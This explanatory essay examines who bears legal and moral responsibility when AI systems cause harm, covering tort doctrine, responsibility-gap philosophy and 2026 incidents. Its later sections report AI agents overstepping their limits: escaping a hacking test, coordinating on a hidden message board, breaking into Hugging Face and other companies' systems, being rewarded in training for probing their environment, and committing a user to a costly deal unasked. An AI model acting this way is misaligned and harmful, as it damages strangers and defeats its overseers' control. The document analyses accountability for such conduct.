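# Who Is Responsible When Advanced AI Causes Harm and Its Developer Denies Blame

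## Who can be held responsible for harm, and on what grounds

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out whole computer tasks on their own. Some have caused harm. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported that their AI systems broke into other companies' computers, including those of the AI firm Hugging Face, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The developer, the company that trains an AI model and decides how to test and release it, may respond that someone else is to blame, or that no one is.

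In the United States, courts judge that reply mostly under tort law, which lets people sue over civil wrongs other than broken contracts. Judges developed most of these rules case by case, and the rules differ from state to state, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan expects tort law to be the main way of governing advanced AI until legislatures impose stronger safety rules that apply before harm occurs. "Responsible" has several meanings, and a developer can be right to deny one kind of responsibility while still bearing another.

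### Cause, explanation, blame and money

In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the legal philosopher Antony Duff gives the example of a car that veers off the road and damages a parked one.

The driver caused the damage and so is causally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that a young child can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it. The driver also owes the other car's owner an explanation. Duff calls this answerability, and argues that in ordinary morality people owe an explanation even for harm they cause by innocent accident. A driver who left without giving one would deserve criticism for that alone.

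Blame depends on why the harm happened. Philosophers often tie moral responsibility to control over what happened and knowledge, or at least a fair chance of knowing, that it might happen. If the steering suddenly fails in a car that the driver has maintained conscientiously, the driver is not to blame for the crash. But if the driver skipped the regular checks, the driver is to blame because of that earlier carelessness, even though nobody could have steered the car at the moment of the crash.

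Someone may have to pay for harm without being to blame for it. Suppose the steering failed because one part was badly made at the factory. Nobody deserves blame, and although the careful driver caused the harm and has to explain it, the driver will probably owe nothing. In most states the manufacturer may have to pay for the damage, even if it took every possible precaution.

Duff also distinguishes two kinds of reply, which helps in sorting developers' denials. I can accept that the damage to your car is mine to answer for but offer an excuse, such as failed steering, or I can deny that it is mine to answer for because Jones drove into your car. A developer that says "We tested the model thoroughly" is offering an excuse, while "the AI did it" is closer to blaming Jones. Duff is writing about morality and criminal law, however. In a tort case, the plaintiff (the person who sues) normally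 has to prove the claim, so a developer can owe an explanation morally before any court has reason to demand one.

### The parties behind an AI system

Several companies and people can be involved when a model causes harm, starting with its developer. The developer may hire a contractor to test the model for dangerous abilities before or after release. Meta, for instance, attributed its model's break-in to Irregular, an outside firm that runs cybersecurity tests for the company. Meta said Irregular had misconfigured a test, which gave the model access to the internet. Irregular did not immediately respond to the Independent Tribune's request for comment.

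A deployer puts the model to use in a product or task. The developer and deployer are often the same company, but not always. Microsoft, for example, built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. The user gives the system its instructions. These parties can divide some of the risk among themselves by contract, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the split between developer and deployer as mainly a matter for such bargaining.

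Strangers harmed by an AI system have no such contract. They might include a company whose servers the system broke into, or someone whose relative fell for a cloned voice. Tort law matters most to them because its basic duty of care does not come from a contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a developer owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

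Strangers are likely to get hurt more often as AI agents spread. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal without approval of each step. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) contrasts this with using a chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email reads the draft before deciding whether to send it, but someone who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference may find that it has already searched the airlines, entered the payment details and bought the ticket. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and the user cannot foresee all of them. An agent's mistake can therefore affect other people before the user has a chance to catch it, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually has to pass through its user first.

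Two incidents that Yao collects show how this happens. In February 2026 a software maintainer who had rejected a coding agent's contribution to a project reported that the agent had then written and published a personal attack on them. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to write blog posts and did not read this one before it appeared. The following month the *New York Times* reported on a man who had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, which left the other party with an agreement that only the agent had made.

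### What a negligence claim has to prove

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed that care. Ramakrishnan considers it the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The plaintiff has to establish duty, breach, causation and damage. In a scenario from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers at an AI company ask a new model to write a computer worm to see whether it can, and the worm escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines.

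*Duty* depends on whether the company was obliged to take care not to harm these particular victims. The owners of the machines never dealt with the company, but that does not matter if it could foresee the risk to them.

*Breach* means that the company failed to take reasonable care, for instance by using a test environment that was not sound enough for something as dangerous as a worm. To decide this, courts look to expert opinion, safety statutes and industry standards, and they generally treat failure to follow those standards as strong evidence of negligence.

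*Causation* has two parts. The plaintiff must show that the damage would not have happened without the breach, so the claim fails if the worm would have got past even a well-built barrier. The breach must also be the "proximate" cause, meaning that its connection to the damage is direct enough for it to be fair to make the defendant pay. This usually depends on foreseeability, that is, whether a reasonable person in the company's position would have expected harm of this kind. The result can depend heavily on how broadly a court describes the "kind", because the escape of some dangerous program from a poorly contained test is much easier to foresee than the exact route a worm takes, which hardly anyone could predict. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

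*Damage* means an injury that the law recognizes. Bodily injury and property damage count, but emotional distress and purely financial loss often do not, which lawyers commonly describe as a limit on the duty of care. This gap could be large for AI. Ramakrishnan imagines a careless developer whose model cheats a stranger out of money while trying to keep its user's online business profitable. Under the standard rules, the stranger has no negligence claim against the developer because the loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan thinks this result is wrong for AI and wants courts to extend the duty.

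### Strict liability and defective products

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of flying rubble from a neighbor's dynamite and a bite from a neighbor's pet tiger. The neighbor has to pay even after taking precautions, because courts class these activities as abnormally dangerous. Judges weigh how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is. AI development might conceivably qualify, but courts are slow to recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous.

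Product liability is the other relevant branch. Its main texts come from the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of judge-made law. The Institute's 1965 rule makes a commercial seller liable for harm from a dangerously defective product even if the seller "has exercised all possible care" and the injured person never bought anything from it, as CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* explains. A 1998 restatement divides defects into three kinds.

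A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and the plaintiff must prove that departure. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas threw out a $215,380 verdict against Ford over a pickup truck whose rear axle assembly had come apart, because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications.

A product has a design defect when its maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Every truck built to the same design might share such a flaw. Ramakrishnan suggests that a chatbot's flaw might lie in its developer's standing instructions. If the developer instructed the model to put great weight on pleasing the user, a plaintiff could argue that this led it to confirm the user's delusions.

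A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. For example, a seller might market a coding agent without mentioning that it sometimes deletes files.

A company's care is irrelevant only for manufacturing defects. Claims about design and warnings depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, which brings them close to negligence, although some states also consider whether a product was less safe than consumers expect. Product liability can protect bystanders as well as buyers, but only where somebody has sold or commercially distributed a product, and most states have not settled whether AI models are products. Ramakrishnan describes a company that keeps a model for its own use as an online sales agent. The model confirms a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The company never sold the model, so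 the brother would have to rely on negligence.

### Why the employer rule does not fit software

Under vicarious liability, one party can be liable for another's wrong. An employer, for example, is liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work. If an employee carelessly hits someone while driving on company business, the employer may be liable even if it hired and trained the driver carefully. It is ordinarily not liable for what employees do outside the job.

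An AI agent doing a company's work is rather like an employee, and some legal scholars have proposed making the company vicariously liable for the agent's harms, as it is for an employee's torts. But vicarious liability requires the employee to have committed a tort, and software cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. It owes no duties and cannot be sued. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), courts treat AI like any other object that can cause harm, much as they treat a dog whose owner should know that it can bite.

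A legislature or court could treat the software as if it were a person and ask what would follow. Ramakrishnan thinks that this works tolerably for deliberate wrongs, such as an agent that hires a hitman, and badly for carelessness. A careless driver falls below the standard of a reasonable driver, but it is unclear what standard applies to a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and burns it down. Comparing the software with human professionals helps only for a while, because once nearly all doctors use a model to diagnose an illness, the model's error rate becomes the profession's. It is also unclear where the software's "job" for its developer ends. An agent that goes out to buy party supplies and defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation has arguably acted outside that job, and a model that anyone can download and run no longer works for its developer in any ordinary sense.

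Still, the rule would fill a gap. An employer can be liable when a salesperson defrauds a customer on the job, but if software does the same thing, the customer may have no claim against the developer.

Some people still blame the AI itself. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of AI harm and divide the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked for a new division among the other three. Participants often moved the AI's share to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. They did this in 27% to 73% of the cases in which they had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts.

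These percentages determine how much the victim can collect, and from whom. For example, a jury might find a victim who lost $100,000 to be 1% at fault, the deployer 1% and the user 98%. Under comparative fault, which divides responsibility among the parties by percentage, the victim loses their own 1% share and can recover $99,000. In some states the deployer owes only its own $1,000. Others apply joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full $99,000 from the deployer and so helps greatly if the user has no money. Some rules are much harsher on victims. Under contributory negligence, for instance, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing.

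### The denials

A developer that contests responsibility will usually be contesting one of the elements above.

- If it says that nobody could have predicted what a learning system would do, and so nobody is to blame, it disputes the control and knowledge that moral blame requires.
- If it says that the AI acted on its own, it disputes causation, the link between the company's conduct and the harm.
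- If it says that the user misused the system, it disputes causation too, or asks the jury to move the percentages onto someone else.
- If it says that it sold no product, it disputes the first thing that a product liability plaintiff has to prove.
- If it says that the system's output is protected speech, it argues that the US Constitution bars the claim even where the plaintiff can prove every element.
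- If it says that the harm was unforeseeable, it disputes proximate cause, and often duty and breach as well.
- If it says that it took reasonable care, it disputes breach, which strict liability does not require.

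## Can anyone be to blame for what a learning system does unpredictably?

Engineers train an AI model rather than writing out its behavior line by line, and the model may then do things that none of them chose or expected. If it causes harm, the developer can say that nobody is to blame because nobody could have predicted the harm. Philosophers have argued about this reply for more than twenty years. They use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no person seems to deserve blame.

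An invented case helps to compare their views. A developer's coding agents carry out 100,000 tasks a week. In tests, they broke a company rule in about one task in a thousand, so the company expects roughly a hundred violations a week, but it cannot predict which rule an agent will break or when. It runs the agents anyway. One agent gets stuck on a task, breaks into a stranger's server to look for the answer, and wipes the data there.

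### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts with ordinary objects. If you burn down your house while using a candle in the normal way, the fire is your responsibility, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the responsibility is the manufacturer's, because nothing about normal candles would have led you to expect that. In both cases responsibility goes to whoever had control. The argument then runs as follows:

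1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of a learning system cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation, so they do not have enough control over it.
3. They therefore do not deserve blame for what it does.

Matthias spends most of the paper on the second premise. A programmer can read every line of a conventional program, so every error in it is the programmer's. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so engineers can only give it test inputs and watch what comes out. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while in use, which makes mistakes unavoidable. Matthias imagines software that runs sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower. During a week-long conference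 on floor 34, it has to learn to keep idle elevators there, and afterwards it has to unlearn this. Suppose it strands an executive for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. A human supervisor would not have helped much either, because the software handles too many variables too quickly for anyone to follow.

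The argument also applies to models that do not keep learning after release. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant (2024) note in *Find the Gap* that a model can also be unpredictable because its workings are opaque, its outputs are partly random, or it interacts with other systems in complicated ways.

On this view, nobody is to blame for the wiped server, because the developer did not choose the break-in and could not have foreseen it. The developer's figure of one violation in a thousand tasks does not change this, because Matthias holds that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to decide who is responsible.

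### Sparrow's autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow asks who could be put on trial for it.

The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on that risk. And if the aircraft has learned from experience to make choices the programmers did not predict, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer looks like a better candidate for blame, but the more the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choices. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and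 is responsible when they do, but shells do not choose their targets. As for the aircraft itself, Sparrow thinks it makes no sense to punish something that cannot suffer. The closest human parallel is a child soldier, who is independent enough that the commander is not fully in control, but not mature enough to be responsible.

This argument helps developers less than it seems to. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the comparison with artillery may hold and the officer remains responsible. The responsibility gap arises only when the machine makes its own decisions in some stronger sense, and Sparrow did not think the weapons of 2007 did so. A developer that says only "we could not predict it" is in the same position as the artillery officer, who remains responsible.

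Sparrow also disagrees with Matthias about what should be done. Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines. Sparrow thinks that a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so armies should not deploy weapons that make this impossible. If the same reasoning applied to coding agents, it would be a reason not to run them, but it would not excuse a company that had already done so.

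In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. The developer's chief executive could do this before launch and could then hardly complain of unfairness later, but nobody has to agree to it.

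### Blame for running it at all

The most common reply to Matthias is that the developer deployed something "predictably unpredictable", as Vallor and Vierkant put it. Even if nobody could have foreseen the particular harm, somebody could have decided not to use an unpredictable machine for the job. This moves the blame to an earlier decision, just as a driver whose steering fails is to blame for skipping the regular checks.

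I think this reply defeats the simple version of the gap, and it certainly fits the invented case. The developer expected about a hundred violations a week. It could not predict from this figure which server an agent would attack, but blame for taking a risk does not require that sort of knowledge. Someone who drives through a town at 100 miles an hour is to blame for taking the risk, even though they do not know whom they will hit, or whether they will hit anyone. Matthias partly concedes the point by allowing, in a footnote, that an elevator manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without properly advertising its dangers.

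Defenders of the gap answer that refusing to use any unpredictable machine would mean giving up large benefits. If a diagnostic system misses fewer cancers than doctors do, a hospital may be right to use it even though it will sometimes make mistakes. That is correct, but it shows only that running an unpredictable system is sometimes justified. Whether this developer was justified depends on how much damage the violations could do, how valuable the work was, and how easily the company could have reduced the risk. If the agents could have done the same work without internet access, the developer has very little excuse.

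Some philosophers conclude that AI raises no new problem here. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) discuss Simpson and Müller's version of this argument, which compares AI with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though the builders took every reasonable precaution, and people accept that nobody is to blame. On this view, people could accept the same of AI, as long as developers make failures as rare as technically feasible and keep the risk to each person low. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what is in dispute, because it is far from clear that anyone can set a standard of reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges.

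The standard is unsettled, but some conduct would fall below any plausible standard, such as measuring a dangerous failure rate and doing nothing about it. Matthias's argument still has force in the hard case, where a developer tests thoroughly, finds no sign of trouble, and is then surprised by what the system does.

### Is there a gap at all?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap and presents moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. As John Danaher summarizes the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), there is no gap whether or not we can trace the harm to a human. If we can, that person is responsible, and if we cannot, nobody is a suitable target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one.

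If the owner of the wiped server wants someone to answer for it, telling them that the demand is mistaken will do little to satisfy them. Tigard takes the demand more seriously in a later article about medicine, *Big Data and the Threat to Moral Responsibility in Healthcare* (2022), and offers three ways to deal with it. Hospitals can explain the technology better, so that patients no longer expect to find a culprit for every error. Someone connected with the harm can take responsibility without being at fault. A truck driver who blamelessly runs over a child, for example, would seem callous if he felt nothing. And people can "blame" the machine in the limited sense of training it to do better.

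In the invented case, the developer would warn the public about its agents, an executive would apologize and help to restore the data, and engineers would retrain the agent. The warning works better for patients, who may at least benefit from the system, than for a stranger who never agreed to the risk. The apology and the help matter a good deal, and a developer can offer both without conceding fault. Retraining may prevent another break-in but does not restore any data.

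Vallor and Vierkant have a deeper objection. They think holding people responsible works largely by teaching them to behave better, and that it can do so only if they are vulnerable to each other's reactions. Software does not mind anger, and although the people behind it could, those in a large organization are often too far removed from the people they harm to have to face them.

### Four gaps, and some that may be welcome

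Part of this disagreement comes from using "responsibility" to mean several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, only one of which is about blame.

| Gap | What is missing | The wiped server |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Probably no gap, because the developer knew how often its agents broke rules |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The engineers may be unable to say why the agent attacked this server |
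| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | No gap here, but there might be one if a government agency had used the agent |
| Active responsibility | People who recognize their duty to prevent harm and act on it | There is a gap if every team thought that rule-breaking was another team's job |

A company can therefore be to blame for something it cannot explain. It may also be reluctant to admit how much it can explain. Even if nobody understands why the agent picked that server, the managers know why they launched the agents after seeing the test results.

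Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are good. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Whatever the doctor does, a patient the doctor had a duty to save will die, and the doctor may feel guilty for years. A machine could make the choice without suffering over it, but this spares the doctor only if nobody then blames the doctor for it.

One worry is that companies would blame their machines to escape responsibility. Danaher discusses this as "agency laundering", using an example from other researchers. Facebook blamed the complexity of its advertising system after the system had helped advertisers to target anti-Semites, although Facebook controlled the system and profited from it. Danaher therefore limits the argument to tragic choices that are handed to reliable machines after open discussion. The coding agents fail the first two conditions,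 because no duty required anybody to break into the server and the developer already knew that its agents were unreliable.

### Too many people, or the wrong one

Even if the developer as a whole is to blame, it may be hard to say who inside it is. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. A software company has a similar problem. One team trained the agents, another tested them, a third gave them internet access, and an executive approved the launch after reading a summary, so each of them can truthfully say that their part was small.

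Thompson rejects the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the group collectively. It is better to ask what each person caused and whether they did it willingly. A manager who read the test results and left internet access on is more to blame than an engineer who never saw them. AI makes this existing problem worse, because an opaque model adds one more contributor that nobody can question.

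Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and finds that responsibility may also fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, but in a moral crumple zone, according to the ethnography organization EPIC's description of Elish's work, the human takes the impact, which protects the technology.

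In the invented case, the person wrongly blamed might be a night-shift contractor who was supposed to watch five hundred agents at once, or the user who typed the original request. The mock jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, who often moved the AI's share of the fault to the user or the victim, may have made a similar mistake. A developer that points to the "human in the loop" should have to show that this person had the time, information and power to stop the agent.

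### Agents that nobody runs

Most of these replies rely on finding someone who decided to release or run the system. That is easy when the agents belong to a known company. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over about 700 agents that hacked into Hugging Face. P.A. Lopez (2026) observes in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that the state knew whom to sue because the agents were OpenAI's.

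Lopez, who founded the advocacy group AI Rights Institute, then imagines an agent called Lucy that has moved its money into a wallet only it controls and copied itself to a rented server. Nobody can work out where it came from, which might be a leading AI lab or a teenager's laptop. Nobody has documented such a system, though Lopez thinks current technology would allow one. In November 2026, the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service, a project meant to help trace agents to whoever launched them, but it seems unlikely to help much with an agent that has no reason to register.

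Lucy raises two problems. The first is a lack of evidence. Somebody may be fully to blame, such as a lab that knew its agents tried to copy themselves and left them connected to the internet, but no one can identify the lab. The second is closer to what Matthias had in mind. If a teenager starts a harmless assistant and a copy of a copy commits fraud two years later, the teenager may have had no reason to expect anything like that. In that case, nobody knowingly ran a dangerous system, so there is no earlier decision to blame.

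Victims may still get compensation when nobody is to blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The owner of the wiped server could sue for negligence even though nobody foresaw the exact break-in, and strict liability would not depend on blame. California bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Matthias mentions that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and Danaher suggests social insurance funds for some harms caused by machines.

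Money does not settle the moral question, however. Vallor and Vierkant doubt that a corporate fine would satisfy the victims of a self-driving car that drove through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam, unless someone also took the blame. Strict liability still requires a defendant, so it fails with an agent like Lucy. Unless someone can trace the agent, its victims would have to rely on their own insurance or a public fund.

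## When the developer says the AI acted on its own

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike Lopez's untraceable Lucy, these agents had a known owner, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21 to be itself. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described the attack as evidence that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

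As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no employee told an agent to attack Hugging Face. But employees decided to leave a test running after an alarm, and they restarted testing two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal server.

### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure everything the models could do, OpenAI ran the test without its classifiers, the automatic filters that stop its public models from carrying out dangerous hacking. It relied instead on keeping the agents off the open internet. That had already failed once, in May, when agents got online during training and began leaving notes for one another on an internal server, which OpenAI calls a message board. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, describes what happened next.

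| Date | What staff saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | They did not shut anything down |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
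| July 5 | After an outage, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server | They took the server offline, canceled the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found |
| July 7 | The fixes were in place | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led responders to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face |
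| July 23–25 | The investigation continued | OpenAI shut down the family of research models involved, then stopped all training and use of the main one |
| July 29 | Staff had found one more version still running | They shut it down |

The agents were online again by July 8, a day after the restart. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, mostly between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI noticed nothing until July 19. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

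Published accounts disagree on some dates, but the differences don't affect what staff knew when they made their decisions. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert from August 3, puts the escape on July 9, but OpenAI's later report puts agents online on July 8, and the first unauthorized access came in May. METR's count covers six days in July, while OpenAI dates the main intrusion to only three, probably because METR included the agents' preparations. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, before it knew that its own agents were responsible, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. A conference timeline quoted in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates that contact to July 16, and OpenAI's report dates it to July 17.

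A court would ask what the on-call staff could see when they made the June 27 decision, even though it looks bad in hindsight. They knew that agents had set up an unapproved communication channel and were using an internal server to reach other parts of the network. They may have thought that some hacking was inevitable in a hacking test. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that they knew an outside company was at risk.

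The restart on July 7 is harder to excuse. By then OpenAI knew that agents had defeated its controls and taken over a server. It had fixed the flaws it found, but according to its report, the leaders handling the incident did not understand that the agents had built a message board or why this mattered. One team had seen the message board in late May and responders had seen it in June, but the warning did not reach the people who decided to restart. This is another example of Thompson's problem of many hands, which may spare individual managers some blame. It helps OpenAI much less, because civil courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to their employer, and a careful company makes sure that such warnings reach whoever is in charge.

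Most of this record comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked METR and another group, Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of July 7 to July 13. No outsider has published an equally detailed account of the decisions in May and June.

### Does "rogue agent" hide who was in charge?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior partly to how it trained and tested them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. Some kept attacking for days after they had the answer because they had misjudged how OpenAI would score it. The company concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

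Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to describing AI agents as "misaligned" or "rogue". In their view, a model's output is the result of human decisions, and an investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved risks building the company's defense for it. They would start with the managers, and they describe the incident as 64 days of ordinary safety failures, from the first warning on May 26 to the last shutdown on July 29. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published their longer report on the incident.

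The timeline mostly supports them, though they sometimes overstate what it shows. They describe the June 27 alert as "overridden", which suggests that someone understood the danger and dismissed it. OpenAI's report supports only the weaker claim that staff investigated the alert and misjudged it. The difference matters in court because misjudging a warning can be negligence, while dismissing an understood danger is closer to recklessness. They also list the 1,200 agents and their messages under June 27, but that figure almost certainly describes the July message board, since OpenAI asked METR to study only July.

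Studying the model does not necessarily help the company either. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and that training had then rewarded this behavior. The company had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. These were the company's choices, and outsiders know about them only because someone asked why the model behaved as it did.

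The Princeton authors have a stronger case when they deny that the agents were uncontrollable. Laurie Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points to the paper that introduced ExploitGym. OpenAI staff helped write the paper, which came out on May 11. In its experiments, GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the hidden answers, but 90 of these did not count because the model had used a flaw other than the assigned one. When the researchers switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, the filters blocked every attempted exploit. Before the first warning, OpenAI therefore had evidence that agents in this test would stray from their assigned target and that it had a way to stop them.

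Voss also gives the best reply on OpenAI's behalf. Engineers remove a car's brakes to run a crash test, and nobody calls the crash a crime. Similarly, a test of a model's full hacking ability is not much use with the filters on. But a crash test takes place on a closed track. If a car had already broken through the fence, the engineers would need to be very sure of the repairs before running another test. OpenAI does not seem to have understood on July 7 how the agents had been working together.

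### Anthropic and its contractor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The models had internet access, although their instructions said they didn't. A model playing a hacker in a made-up scenario could therefore end up attacking a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository.

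Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It found the records in August while preparing material for METR. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how often Claude attacks strangers when it gets the chance. The first review covered runs in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, and many of those models may never have tried to get online.

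The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler names the partner in the three July disclosures as Irregular, the contractor that Meta also blamed for its model's break-in. In July, Anthropic described the cause as "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described the cause as "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment". Both can be true, but the second description places the fault with the contractor rather than with both parties.

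Irregular controlled the test environment and was probably best placed to notice its internet connection. If Irregular promised Anthropic an isolated environment and then set it up wrongly, most of the fault would be Irregular's. If the two companies never made clear who was supposed to cut the connection, both were careless. It isn't clear from public statements which of these happened.

Anthropic would have some responsibility in either case. It supplied models without their usual safeguards and told them they were offline without making sure they were. Under ordinary tort law, a company is usually not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but it is liable for its own carelessness in choosing, instructing or checking the contractor. Courts also make exceptions for especially dangerous work, where the hiring company cannot hand its duty to someone else. A hacking test with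 the safeguards removed might well count as especially dangerous.

Anthropic now requires such partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards. A victim could not use this change to prove that the earlier arrangement was negligent, because US courts generally exclude evidence of later repairs for that purpose. The rule exists so that companies are not afraid to fix problems.

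The two developers failed in different ways. OpenAI continued despite receiving alarms. Anthropic had evidence of the January incident in its records but did not notice it for about seven months. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three organizations in the July disclosure had not noticed the intrusions either. If Anthropic had not told them, they might never have known whom to sue.

If both companies were negligent and California law applied, the split of fault might not matter much to a victim. The state applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as the cost of repairing systems, so the victim could recover the full amount of those losses from either company. Anthropic and Irregular could then dispute who should bear the cost, and their contract might already decide it.

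### From an airline's chatbot to a California statute

A company had earlier tried something like the autonomy defense over a much smaller sum. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page on the website correctly said that Air Canada did not grant the reduction after the trip. Moffatt paid full price, applied for the reduction and did not get it.

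Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal paraphrased this argument as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for the information on its website. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

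The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was easy because the chatbot was doing the job Air Canada had given it, answering a customer's question. A case in which an agent attacks a stranger against its developer's wishes is harder.

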